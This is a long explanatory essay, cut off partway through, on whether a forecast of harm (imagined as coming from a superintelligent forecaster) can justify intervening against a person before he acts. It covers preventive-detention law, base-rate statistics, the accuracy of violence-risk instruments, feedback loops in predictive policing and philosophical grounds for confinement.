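# Preventive Intervention Against Predicted Harm Before a Person Acts

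## What it means to act on a forecast of harm

Preventive intervention means interfering with a person to stop harm that the person has not yet done. It ranges from a warning to preventive detention, which is confining someone because of predicted danger rather than to punish a past offence. Lawyers and philosophers study such measures as preventive justice, and they disagree largely about when, if ever, a forecast about someone entitles others to use force against that person. The disagreement would be sharpest if the forecaster were a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, including forecasting.

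In a hypothetical case, Marek has broken no law, but a forecaster estimates a 0.30 probability that he will kill his former business partner in thirty days. If Marek sets out armed on that day, the forecaster raises the probability to 0.90.

If the forecaster is well calibrated, so that events given 30% happen 30% of the time, and Marek can kill his partner only by setting out armed on that last day, then the chance that he sets out armed is 0.30 divided by 0.90, or one in three. Among thirty men in Marek's position, with nobody interfering, twenty never leave home with the weapon, and nine of the ten who do go on to kill. On the first day, Marek could be any of the thirty. Twenty-one of them kill nobody, even though a probability of 0.30 is far higher than the base rate of murder (the share of a population that commits murder in a given period).

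### What the forecast is about

A forecaster can attach a probability to a place, to a type of person or to one named person, and the choice affects whom a response burdens. If the forecast concerns a street, the police can send a patrol there without singling anybody out. If it concerns a type, say men who are in a lawsuit with a former partner and have recently bought a gun, any measure falls on everyone who fits, including those who would never hurt anyone. In *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling*, the legal scholars Beyleveld and Brownsword distinguish restrictions on people as individuals from restrictions on people as members of a class. The two can be hard to separate, because a forecast about one man usually relies on what similar men have done. But one can still ask how much of Marek's 0.30 comes from things he has said and done, and how much from features he shares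 with strangers.

Danger, intention and attempt are also distinct. Marek can be dangerous before he has thought of killing, since the forecaster may have foreseen a decision that he will make in the third week. He has an intention once he has made that decision, and he makes an attempt once he starts to carry it out. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Future threat* notes that criminal law has traditionally dealt with crimes already committed, with attempt and conspiracy as major exceptions. Parliament in Britain has since criminalised conduct at earlier stages. Lucia Zedner, a professor of criminal justice at Oxford, gives an example in the Centre's *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, a person who intends an act of terrorism commits an offence by any conduct in preparation for it, even buying a map or a railway timetable, and the maximum sentence is life.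 Prosecutors must still prove the intention, whereas a forecaster can arrive at 0.30 for Marek without finding one.

Marek could spend a month in the same cell under preventive detention or a prison sentence, but the reason for holding him would differ, with practical consequences. Punishment expresses blame for something done. Preventive detention should be no harsher than safety requires, and it is justified only while the danger lasts. Prepunishment differs from both because it would punish Marek now for an offence that he will commit later. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the difference between prevention and punishment when it upheld a law that lets federal judges hold dangerous defendants before trial. The Court held that Congress had written the provisions "not as punishment for dangerous individuals" but to deal with crimes that people commit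 while on release. Three justices dissented. Zedner concedes that the word "pre-punishment" usefully acknowledges the punitive side of measures that officials call preventive, but she objects to it because it opens the way to censure before anyone deserves it.

The 0.30 is a forecast without intervention, meaning the probability that Marek does the harm if nobody interferes. Suppose the police post a guard outside the partner's house and request a new forecast. This forecast takes the guard into account and is 0.02. If an official takes the 0.02 as proof that Marek was harmless all along and sends the guard home, the risk will return to 0.30.

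The same confusion can arise afterwards. If the partner is alive on the thirty-first day, nobody can tell from that whether the guard saved him or whether Marek was a false positive, a person predicted to do harm who would not have done it. Beyleveld and Brownsword consider the objection that "false positive" has no clear meaning in prevention, because the intervention removed the event that would have settled the matter. They answer that criminal courts have much the same problem, since judges have no direct access to what a defendant did and can only revise their beliefs when new evidence appears. Their answer gives the term a meaning, but mistakes in prevention are still harder to discover than wrongful convictions, because the real culprit may confess to a crime, while no witness can describe a decision that Marek never got to make.

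### Six things one could do about Marek

Someone who takes the 0.30 seriously has more choices than locking Marek up or doing nothing. In rising order of force, they are:

1. Talk to Marek. A friend or a police officer tells him what people fear and asks what is going on. He can walk away from the conversation.
2. Warn the target. The partner can then change his habits, leave town or try to make peace. Marek keeps his freedom, though perhaps not his good name.
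3. Guard the target. This can work even if Marek is determined, and most of the burden falls on the partner and on whoever pays for the guard.
4. Remove the weapon. Marek loses something that he lawfully owns, and he may find a substitute.
5. Stop Marek at the door. Officers wait until the last day and hold him only if he sets out armed, when the figure is 0.90.
6. Detain him. If officers do this on the first day, they take a month of his life on a figure of 0.30.

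This order is rough, because a warning can frighten the partner into striking first, and some people would rather hand over a gun than have a former colleague told that they may be killers. Still, the more forceful responses leave Marek less chance to desist, meaning less opportunity to decide against the act. Talking to him leaves that chance intact, while detaining him on the first day removes it. It is natural, then, to give each response its own confidence threshold, the lowest probability of harm at which that response is allowed. Few people, for example, would require a probability of 0.90 before having a conversation.

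One kind of measure is not on the list because it is not aimed at Marek. If his partner's office building admits nobody carrying a weapon, neither Marek nor anyone else can shoot the partner there. This is practical preclusion, which makes a harmful act impossible without singling out anyone likely to commit it. Beyleveld and Brownsword's examples include supermarket trolleys whose wheels lock when a customer tries to take them out of bounds. Preclusion avoids accusing Marek, but it restricts what everyone can do, including people who are not the subject of any forecast.

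### Two duties that pull apart

*Preventive Justice* (Ashworth and Zedner, 2014), a study of coercive measures that states use to prevent harm, is the classic statement of the difficulty. Ashworth and Zedner accept that the state has a core duty to protect its citizens, but they say it also has a duty of justice, which includes the duty "to treat persons as responsible moral agents" and to respect their human rights. The values behind the duty of justice include respect for autonomy and the use of coercion only as a last resort, and the law expresses this duty through requirements such as reasonable suspicion and the presumption of innocence. They argue that the two duties conflict because protection may call for intervention before there are grounds for reasonable suspicion, on weaker evidence than those requirements demand, or even against innocent people.

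In Marek's case, each duty is owed to a particular person. If the authorities do nothing and the partner dies, the partner's family can say that officials knew of a 0.30 chance of murder and did nothing. If the authorities detain Marek, he can say that they treated him like a cracked dam. A responsible agent is someone who can be given reasons and held to account for what he does next, and authorities who detain Marek on the first day do neither.

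The conflict between the two duties is harder to resolve at some levels of force than at others. A frank conversation serves both, since it may lower the risk and it treats Marek as someone who can choose. Guarding the partner protects him while asking little of Marek. The conflict becomes severe when the milder measures are unavailable or likely to fail, and much of the argument over preventive justice depends on how often that happens.

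### Powers that officials already have

Officials have long had legal powers to act before harm occurs. *Surety for the Peace*, a chapter of an early English manual for justices of the peace, describes one such power. If a person swore before a justice that he was afraid of someone, the justice could order the feared person to find sureties, people who would answer for his keeping the peace. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court described the later American form, in which a magistrate who suspected someone of future misbehaviour could require him to post a bond, jail him if he did not, and declare the money forfeit if he broke the peace. With one justice dissenting, the Court drew on that history to uphold a ban on gun possession by a man under a domestic violence restraining order, after a court had found him a credible threat to his partner's safety.

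Other powers go as far as detention. The law at issue in *Salerno* lets a federal judge hold an arrested person before trial if the government shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would reasonably assure the safety of others. In the same case, the U.S. Supreme Court listed other kinds of detention it had accepted, including the confinement of mentally unstable people who present a danger to the public. Ashworth and Zedner devote chapters to police stop-and-search, civil preventive orders, the detention of people with contagious diseases, and immigration control.

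Most of these powers require more than a forecast and would not apply to Marek, so they do not show that the law already permits force on a forecast alone. Bail detention requires an arrest, quarantine an infection or exposure to one, and civil commitment usually a mental disorder. Rahimi had already dragged his girlfriend to his car and fired a gun as she fled when she sought the restraining order. The surety comes closest to permitting force on a forecast alone, since one person's sworn fear could be enough to start the process, but a man faced jail only if he did not provide the required guarantee.

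### Dick's story and the word "pre-crime"

Popular discussion of these questions takes much of its vocabulary from Philip K. Dick's science fiction story *The Minority Report*, published in January 1956. In the story, a police agency called Precrime relies on three mutants, the "precogs", who see one or two weeks ahead. The police confine future offenders in a camp before they can act, and felonies have fallen by 99.8%. The head of the agency, John Anderton, admits to a new assistant, "We're taking in individuals who have broken no law." He adds that the agency claims these people are culpable, that they claim to be innocent, and that in a sense they are innocent. The camp is therefore closer to prepunishment than to quarantine.

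McCulloch and Pickering (2009), in *Pre-Crime and Counter-Terrorism*, trace the term "pre-crime" to this story, which Steven Spielberg filmed in 2002. Criminologists adopted the term, including Zedner, who used it in *Pre-crime and post-criminology?* to describe a society that sees crime mainly as a risk to prevent, rather than, as in the older view, a wrong to respond to afterwards. The story also often comes up in debates about software that predicts behaviour. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy says it is hard to imagine a discussion of AI predictions about people that doesn't mention it.

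The plot of Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report" turns on the difference between a forecast that leaves out its own effects and one that includes them. Precrime arrests people before they commit the crimes it predicts, and one of its cards names Anderton as the future killer of Leopold Kaplan, a retired general he has never heard of. In the first precog's report, Anderton kills Kaplan. The second report includes the effect of Anderton seeing the first, and in it he decides against the murder. The third includes the effect of the second. In it, Anderton realises that Kaplan means to use his innocence to destroy Precrime, and so he kills him. The first and third reports both predict the killing, but through different chains of events, so they do not form a real majority. Kaplan tells a crowd that every such forecast becomes invalid as soon as somebody possesses it. Minutes later Anderton,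 who has studied all three reports, shoots him. Telling a person about a forecast can change what he does, and in Dick's story it can lead Anderton either to decide against the killing or to commit it.

Anderton's wife suggests that the thousands of people in the camp might also have changed their minds: "We could have told them the truth." He replies that the risk would have been too great. Precrime used the most forceful response without first trying the mildest, which was to tell people what had been predicted. Zedner, in her essay for the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, finds it ironic that Dick took care to keep an alternative future open, while the politicians and commentators who borrowed his word speak of crime as if it were predetermined.

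### What a better forecaster would change

The usual objection to detaining someone like Marek is that the forecast may be wrong. Zedner raises it, arguing that trying to determine who poses a risk tests the limits of our predictive capacity. She also warns against letting philosophers' thought experiments about perfect foresight shape policy when complete predictability does not exist. A superintelligence might weaken this objection, but how much would depend on how it improved the forecasts. Better calibration alone would still give Marek 0.30, and twenty-one of the thirty men would still be harmless. Each man's figure would move towards 0 or 1 if the forecaster could tell the nine who would do harm from the twenty-one who would not.

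If Marek's figure rose to 0.99 on the first day, he could no longer argue convincingly that he was probably harmless. He would need an objection that does not depend on the forecast's accuracy, either that he has done nothing yet or that he could still decide not to cause harm. Zedner makes this kind of argument when she objects that pre-punishment denies people the chance to remain innocent. People who now oppose preventive detention because forecasts can be wrong would have to decide whether they also share her objection.

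A system that could predict the murder in such detail might also predict what Marek would do after an honest conversation, or after his partner left town for a week. Anderton could argue that telling people the truth was too risky, but officials with such a system would find that excuse harder to make.

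## Reading and checking a forecast about a person

An official who receives the figure of 0.30 for Marek must decide whether to believe it. Four measures describe how good a forecasting method is, and people often confuse them.

Sensitivity is how often the method flags people who will do the harm. Specificity is how often it leaves harmless people unflagged, and the false-positive rate is how often it flags them by mistake. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who would have done the harm, so it matters most to anyone who is flagged. Calibration concerns stated probabilities rather than flags.

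A method can do well on one of these and be useless on another. A forecaster who gave every person in the country the base rate of murder would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast would not help the police distinguish Marek from anyone else.

### Ten killers in a million people

Suppose that ten people in a population of 1,000,000 will kill somebody during the period that a forecast covers. A test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. On average it would sort the population like this:

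| | Will kill | Will not kill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 998,990 | 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The test flags roughly 1,010 people, of whom about 1% would kill. It is rarely wrong about a harmless person, but so many people are harmless that it flags about a thousand of them along with the ten who would kill. An official who hears "99%" and concludes that a flagged man is 99% likely to kill has confused sensitivity with positive predictive value and overestimated the risk about a hundredfold.

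If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, nearly everything depends on *f*. A test that caught all ten killers and still flagged 0.1% of the others would leave the positive predictive value at about 1%. To raise it to 95%, the test could flag only about half a harmless person per million, which means a false-positive rate of roughly one in two million. That is some 1,900 times lower than a rate that already looked very small. (Whether 95% would be enough to justify force is a separate matter.)

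The same reasoning shows how much Marek's forecaster is claiming. If Marek began as an ordinary member of this population, his chance of killing was 1 in 100,000. To raise that to 0.30, the forecaster needs evidence that is about 43,000 times more common among people who are about to kill than among people who are not. A lawsuit and a newly bought gun are far too weak, since plenty of harmless people have both, but a written plan with a date and an address might be strong enough. A reader can fairly ask the forecaster what evidence raised the figure so much, and be suspicious if the answer is a list of traits that Marek shares with thousands of strangers.

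### How well violence-risk instruments perform

Prisons and psychiatric hospitals have for decades used structured instruments, which are checklists of risk factors, such as age and past violence, that produce a score or a category like "high risk". *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled replication studies of nine common instruments. The studies followed 24,847 people in 13 countries for an average of about four years, and nearly a quarter offended in that time.

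When a rating of moderate or high risk counted as a flag, the instruments for violence flagged 92% of the people who later became violent (their sensitivity) and 64% of those who did not (a specificity of 36%). The median positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who later became violent, was 41%. Fazel and colleagues express this as a "number needed to detain" of two, meaning officials would have to detain two flagged people to prevent one incident. The instruments were better at identifying people who posed little danger, since 91% of those rated low risk stayed non-violent. The review concluded that the evidence did not support using such tools as the only basis for detention.

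Even the 41% depends on whom the researchers studied. They drew their samples from prisons and psychiatric services, and in the typical violence sample 32% of people offended. An instrument with the same sensitivity and specificity, applied to the million people above, would flag about 640,000 of them, and roughly one in 70,000 of those would kill. Marek has no record and no diagnosis, so the right comparison group for him is the million people, not the researchers' samples.

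Newer reviews mostly report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In 2012 the median AUC for violence instruments was 0.72. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people leaving secure hospitals and found pooled AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72 for violent reoffending. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) found an AUC of 0.72 for the revised version of one of the best-known instruments. The populations differ, but there is little sign of progress between 2012 and 2026.

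An AUC also doesn't measure calibration, so it can't tell an official what matters most about a forecast of 0.30, which is whether about 30% of people given that forecast go on to do the predicted harm. Halving every probability would ruin a forecaster's calibration but leave its ranking of people, and therefore its AUC, unchanged. Au and colleagues planned to pool results on calibration but could not because so few studies reported them. They also rated all 15 of their studies at high risk of bias. Ogonah and colleagues found that one study in 50 reported calibration. For most instruments in use, then, nobody can say with much confidence whether a stated probability of 30% is accurate.

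That one study concerned FoVOx, a Swedish tool that estimates the probability of violent reoffending after forensic psychiatric care. In *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026) have since tested it on 767 patients who left care between 2014 and 2023. Its calibration was good overall, although it somewhat overstated the highest risks at 12 months. It ranked these patients by risk less accurately than the group its designers used to build it, with an AUC of about 0.70 compared with 0.77.

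Most of the patients received probabilities below 10%. If officials had acted only on people at 20% or above, they would have identified 2% of those who reoffended within 12 months and 22% of those who did so within 24. Acting at 5% would have identified 70% and 90% over the same periods, but it would also have flagged 43% and 65% of the patients who did not reoffend. Sivak and colleagues point out that these results do not mean the tool misclassified people. Even a well-calibrated forecaster may give few high probabilities, and much of the violence came from the large group of patients who each posed a small risk.

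None of this justifies going back to intuition. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024), a meta-analysis of 31 studies that compared the two directly, found that the tools predicted offending better than unaided judgement. But forecasts need updating. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* showed that models become seriously inaccurate if they ignore the time a person has gone without offending. In Marek's case, the figure from the first day should be updated if nineteen quiet days have passed.

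Machine learning has so far done little to improve the prediction of suicide and self-harm, the closest comparison in medicine. These acts are also rare and may depend on a late, private decision. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reports that the algorithms gave a low-risk rating to more than half of the people who later went to hospital for self-harm or died by suicide. The algorithms were no better than older questionnaires, though most of the underlying studies were of poor or uncertain quality.

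### Predicting the course of a life

Violence might be unusually hard to predict, so it helps to look at more ordinary outcomes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition built on a long-running American survey of more than 4,000 families. Teams received thousands of variables on each family, from the child's birth to age nine, and predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The organisers withheld some of the true outcomes and used them to score the entries.

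None of the 160 teams predicted the outcomes accurately. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth for the other four outcomes. A simple regression on four variables predicted nearly as well as the most elaborate entries.

This result shows that a large dataset and strong methods can still produce poor forecasts of individuals, which the teams found out only because somebody had held back the answers. It does not prove that lives are unpredictable. The survey's rounds were years apart and recorded nothing of what family members said to one another in between, whereas a superintelligence might read Marek's messages every day.

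Researchers now run similar tests with digital twins, which are language models that receive one person's past answers and predict how that person would answer new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered hundreds of questions on personality, reasoning and economic choices. Twins built from it were about 72% accurate. Participants did not perfectly match their own answers two weeks later, so researchers divide the twins' accuracy by the participants' consistency, which gives about 88%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites the same results and adds that the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers examined.

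A model can reach an average of 88% by predicting what people in general tend to say, even if it captures little about the particular person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether predictions of personality reflected the individual, including people with unusually high or low scores. In many configurations, the predictions stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 gave the most convincing individual predictions, but only for some traits. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have followed, so the result doesn't show the limit of what models can do. Still, any model could score well on average while predicting unusual people poorly, which matters here because someone about to commit murder is far from average.

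However, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* notes that Centaur, a model trained specifically on human behaviour, improves prediction for participants and experiments it has not seen. *Synthetic Personalities* reports work in which giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals. Special training may therefore improve predictions where a description of the person does not.

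Even a perfect score on such tests would be weak evidence that murder can be predicted. Survey questions have several common answers, and a forecaster who gets one question wrong can soon get another right. Murder is so rare that someone who predicted "no" for each of the million people would be right 99.999% of the time and would find no killers. Choosing an option on a questionnaire also has no consequences for the person answering, so it may be a poor guide to what that person would do with a gun in his hand.

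Success at forecasting public events is also weak evidence that a system can forecast what one person will do. An AI system that beats the best human forecasters on elections, wars and interest rates can predict an election without knowing how any one voter will vote, because the oddities of millions of voters largely cancel out. A forecast about Marek has to account for his own oddities. Newspapers and statistics offices document public events in great detail, whereas the decisive facts about Marek may be in his head, or may not exist until the third week. Forecasting tournaments also tend to ask questions whose answers are in real doubt, so a system could be well calibrated between 10% and 90% and still be very bad at telling one chance in a hundred thousand from one in a thousand. Public questions resolve every week in full view, so the system and its critics can learn from its mistakes,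 but when a forecast leads to an arrest, nobody finds out whether the person would have acted.

### Why acting on a forecast hides its errors

Suppose the authorities detain all 1,010 people whom the test flagged, and none of them kills anyone. If the test had been worthless and had picked 1,010 people at random, almost certainly none of them would have killed anyone either, so the two programmes would have the same record.

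In *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*, Henry Steadman argued that American psychiatrists in the 1970s had little ability to predict violence, but hardly anyone could observe their false positives because those people were locked up. When someone psychiatrists had judged safe became violent, the newspapers reported it. He wrote, as a criticism, that "the record of psychiatric overprediction is practically unblemished".

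Statisticians call one form of this the selective labels problem, a name that Lakkaraju and colleagues used in a 2017 paper. The "label" is the true outcome, and it exists only for people who were left free. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge holds 40 of them because of something in their manner and releases the other 60, of whom 3 reoffend. The rate among those released is 5%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the 40 would have reoffended, to 43%, if all of them would have. Nobody can narrow that range from the data without an assumption about how the judge chose. A system that learns from the 60 and then assesses the next hundred makes such an assumption, even if its designers are unaware of it.

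A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) called this performative prediction. If word gets round that the police consider Marek a likely killer, he may lose his job and his friends, and the forecast will have added to the danger. A forecast can also make the harm less likely. Suppose officials post a guard whenever the figure for someone like Marek exceeds 0.10, and engineers retrain the system on the outcomes. The system learns to give such men a figure of 0.02, which is their probability of killing when a guard is posted. Officials then stop posting guards, and the killings that follow push the figure back up at the next retraining.

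Under that rule, no single forecast can be correct, because the probability of harm is 0.02 with a guard, which any forecast above 0.10 triggers, and 0.30 without one. The solution is to train and report a separate forecast of what would happen without intervention, but that forecast is hard to check because officials may never allow the situation it describes to occur.

Police patrols can create a related feedback loop. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Each month they patrol the district with the longer record, and they record ten offences there and none in the other. After a year the totals are 131 and 10. Software using these records would estimate that the first district has far more crime, and each patrol would seem to confirm it. Ensign and colleagues analysed this mechanism mathematically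 in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018).

Lists of named people, such as the one Chicago police kept, carry the same risk, because officers who watch a man closely will record more of what he does. They might have recorded just as much about his neighbour if they had watched the neighbour as closely.

### The Baxstrom patients

Outside events occasionally free people whom officials had classed as dangerous. Johnnie Baxstrom was serving a sentence for assault in New York when the state moved him to Dannemora, a prison-run hospital for convicts with mental illness. His sentence ended in December 1961, but the state kept him there because psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the law, since he had received neither a jury trial nor a proper review of whether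 he was dangerously ill. The state then transferred 967 patients from Dannemora and a similar hospital to 18 civil mental hospitals, whose staff had dreaded their arrival.

These patients are valuable evidence because they were moved because of a point of law, not because a doctor thought they had become safe. Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* describes a follow-up that began in 1970. His team obtained the hospital records of all 967 patients and studied 199 randomly chosen men and all 47 women in detail. They also collected arrest and conviction records and tried to find the patients who were living in the community.

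*The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports that after four years about half of the patients were still in civil hospitals, 27% were in the community and 14% had died. Only 3% were in a prison or a hospital for the criminally insane. In the detailed sample, Steadman found some record of assault, in hospital or outside, for 20%. The civil hospitals had at some point released 121 people in the sample, who had spent an average of more than two years in the community. Police arrested 21 of them. Courts convicted nine, mostly of misdemeanours, and the felony convictions were for grand larceny, possession of a dangerous weapon and robbery.

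This result supports only limited conclusions, because New York moved the patients to other hospitals, where staff supervised them and decided whom to release. The low rate of violence therefore occurred under a milder intervention, and nobody knows what it would have been without any. The patients were also middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in institutions for the criminally insane. Some may have been dangerous when they arrived and become less so with age. Steadman stressed that they did not resemble the younger people such hospitals were then admitting.

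He also compared the Baxstrom patients with 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for the same transfer in the two preceding years. Hospitals recorded assaults by 6% of the approved patients and 20% of the Baxstrom patients. Among those released, police rearrested 12% of the approved patients and 17% of the Baxstrom patients. So the psychiatrists' choices may have had some predictive value, but the approved patients were about ten years older at transfer, which could account for much of the difference.

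Even with four years of outcomes, the researchers struggled to tell the dangerous patients from the rest. Only 26 of the 967 patients had to return to a hospital for the criminally insane. Those 26 were younger and scored higher on the team's own scale of criminal history, but more than 90% of the patients with high scores never returned.

A later comparison avoids the problem of age and long confinement. Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed defendants in New York who were unfit to stand trial. Two court-appointed psychiatrists had rated some of them dangerous and others not. Steadman reports that over three years, police arrested 14% of the released "dangerous" group for a violent crime (13 of 96) and 16% of the released "not dangerous" group (11 of 70). The group rated dangerous had the lower rate, though a difference that small could easily be chance. This is evidence about clinical opinion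 half a century ago, and structured instruments have since improved on it. But courts were detaining people because of those opinions, and no one could have discovered from the usual records of such detentions how poorly the opinions predicted violence.

### Tests that remain possible

The cleanest way to check a forecaster is with silent forecasts. Testers seal the predictions so that nobody acts on them, then compare them with what happened once the forecast period ends. This would do little harm if the predicted crime were shoplifting, but appalling harm if it were murder. To be 95% confident that more than 95% of flagged people really would kill, the testers would need to see about 59 flagged people in a row go on to kill. At the base rate used earlier, they would have to cover about six million people to find that many, and 59 victims would die during the test.

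Testers can avoid this by using past cases, giving the system all records up to an earlier date and asking it to predict what happened next. This adds no deaths, but if the system was trained on later news reports, those reports may have named the murderers. Old files also lack much of what a forecaster could find out about Marek today, and they record outcomes only for people whom the authorities of the time left alone.

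Randomised release is another way to get round selective labels. Officials draw lots to decide whom to hold from a group of people the forecaster calls dangerous. Since only chance separates those held from those released, the behaviour of the people released shows what the others would have done if released. Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so researchers can gain part of the same benefit by comparing the defendants of strict and lenient judges.

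Randomised release becomes harder to defend as the forecasts improve. If the instrument has a positive predictive value of 41%, there is a good case for releasing some people to see whether they offend. If a superintelligence gives someone a 0.99 probability of committing murder, hardly anyone would agree to release that person by lottery, yet that is the figure that most needs checking before officials rely on it. A lottery between milder measures would be easier to accept, for example a conversation for half of the group and a conversation plus a guard for the rest. This would show whether the guard helps, but not whether the forecast is right about what would happen without intervention, because everyone in the trial receives some intervention.

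Forecasters can also be tested on related events that nobody tries to prevent, such as whether Marek will miss his next court hearing, or whether he will drive past his partner's house or write to him this week. These questions resolve within days, they concern the same man, and there can be hundreds of them. If a system is badly calibrated on them, that is a strong reason not to trust its 0.30 forecast.

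Success on these questions would be weaker evidence than failure, because the last step may differ from all the earlier ones. If officers secretly wait outside and always stop armed men at the door, they can check whether one man in three in Marek's position sets out armed, but not whether nine in ten of those would have killed, because the officers also stop any who might have turned back on the way.

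### Telling Marek what the forecaster expects

Keeping a forecast from the person is useful in these tests partly because someone who hears a forecast can set out to prove it wrong. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of predictability. *The paradox of predictability* (Gijsbers, 2021) traces the modern debate to the philosopher Michael Scriven. For example, you predict that I will go left, so I go right. This seems to clash with the idea that in a deterministic universe, where earlier states fix all later ones, a good enough predictor could foresee everything.

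Even a simple device can defeat a forecast announced to it, just as a person can. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses a device designed to act against any prediction revealed to it. For example, a lamp could have a circuit that switches it off when the predictor announces "on" and switches it on when the predictor announces "off". Even a predictor who knows every detail of the wiring cannot make a true announcement to the lamp. The predictor still knows what the lamp will do, however, and can privately tell a bystander, "I am about to announce 'on', so the lamp will stay off", and be right every time.

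Philosophers disagree about what the paradox of predictability shows. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, hold that determinism implies that an observer outside the universe could in principle predict everything in it, but not that a predictor inside the universe, whose predictions can affect what happens, could do the same. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. Gijsbers recounts an older objection from Lewis and Richardson that Scriven's story makes contradictory assumptions about how fast the two sides can compute.

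The paradox has limited practical consequences for Marek. He can falsify an announced "you will kill him" by sparing his partner, but if he is set on murder, he has no reason to do that just to prove the forecaster wrong. Probabilities are also harder to defy than flat statements. Suppose a higher figure sobers Marek, so that his chance of killing is 0.30 minus one-fifth of the figure he hears. If the forecaster announces 0.30, the true chance drops to 0.24 and the announcement is wrong, but if it announces 0.25, the true chance is also 0.25. As long as the effect of the announcement changes smoothly with the figure, at least one figure stays true after Marek hears it. The lamp has no such figure because it jumps from one response to the other.

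The paradox does not arise if the forecast is kept secret and Marek cannot work out what it says. A sealed prediction about him could still be accurate, so the argument does not prove that a superintelligence must be wrong about him. But a forecast is hard to keep secret once officials act on it. If they post a guard at his partner's door, Marek can infer roughly what the forecaster thinks and react as he would have reacted to the number. If they arrest him instead, he will also learn of the forecast, because at any fair hearing they would have to tell him why they are holding him, but by then he is in a cell and has no way to prove it wrong.

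## Finding a ground for restraining someone who has done nothing yet

Officials could learn how likely Marek is to kill from a forecaster that passed every test described so far, but they would still need to justify using force against him on the basis of that likelihood. The law mostly recognises two reasons for confining people, and neither applies to him.

### The gap between desert and disease

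People in free societies accept many limits on their liberty for the common good, and avoiding serious danger is a greater good than most. In *Neither Desert nor Disease*, Morse (1999) asks why they nonetheless especially fear the power to confine dangerous people. His title refers to the two usual grounds for confinement. The state imprisons responsible people for their crimes in proportion to their blame (desert), and it confines people who are dangerous because of an illness and so are not responsible for the danger (disease). Marek has committed no crime and is of sound mind, so neither ground applies to him.

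The legal scholar Michael Corrado describes the gap with two rules, according to *The Preventive State*, Law & Liberty's review of his book *Presumed Dangerous*. The state may use only punishment and the threat of it to control crime by people who are generally responsible for what they do, however dangerous they are. It may use only preventive detention and treatment to control crime by dangerous people who lack that responsibility. Corrado thinks American courts have weakened both rules in pursuit of security.

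Two U.S. Supreme Court rulings bear on whether a state can confine someone only because he is dangerous. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Court ruled that Louisiana could not keep holding Terry Foucha, whom a court had found not guilty by reason of insanity. A hospital committee had concluded that he was no longer mentally ill but was still dangerous. Five years later, in *Kansas v. Hendricks*, the Court let Kansas confine a man who had already served his sentence for child molestation. *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (Slobogin, 2011) argues that even this ruling suggests danger is not enough, because the Court required proof that such a man has great difficulty controlling his behaviour, which nobody has suggested is true of Marek.

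Morse would leave the gap open. In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy* (2011), he considers detaining people simply because the good effects outweigh the bad. He finds the idea coherent but politically and practically unacceptable, and he admits that detaining people only for desert or disease will make the public somewhat less safe. In Marek's case, the partner might be harmed as a result. Other writers have offered five grounds for closing at least part of the gap.

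### Quarantine

Ferdinand Schoeman compared dangerous people with carriers of disease in *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1979). The argument runs:

1. The state may confine someone who may be carrying a deadly infection, even if he has done nothing wrong, when others need that protection.
2. Someone who is likely to commit serious violence threatens others in a way that is morally similar.
3. So the state may confine him too, even if he has done nothing wrong.

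The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso have since built a theory of criminal justice on this comparison. They deny that anyone has the kind of free will that basic desert would require. In *Crime Protection and Compassion*, Pereboom (2021) calls desert basic when it does not rest on some further moral consideration, such as the good that punishment might do. *Criminal Justice As Social Justice*, a review of Caruso's book *Rejecting Retributivism*, traces his case for confinement to the right of self-defence. On his view, society may separate people who threaten it, whether or not they deserve to suffer.

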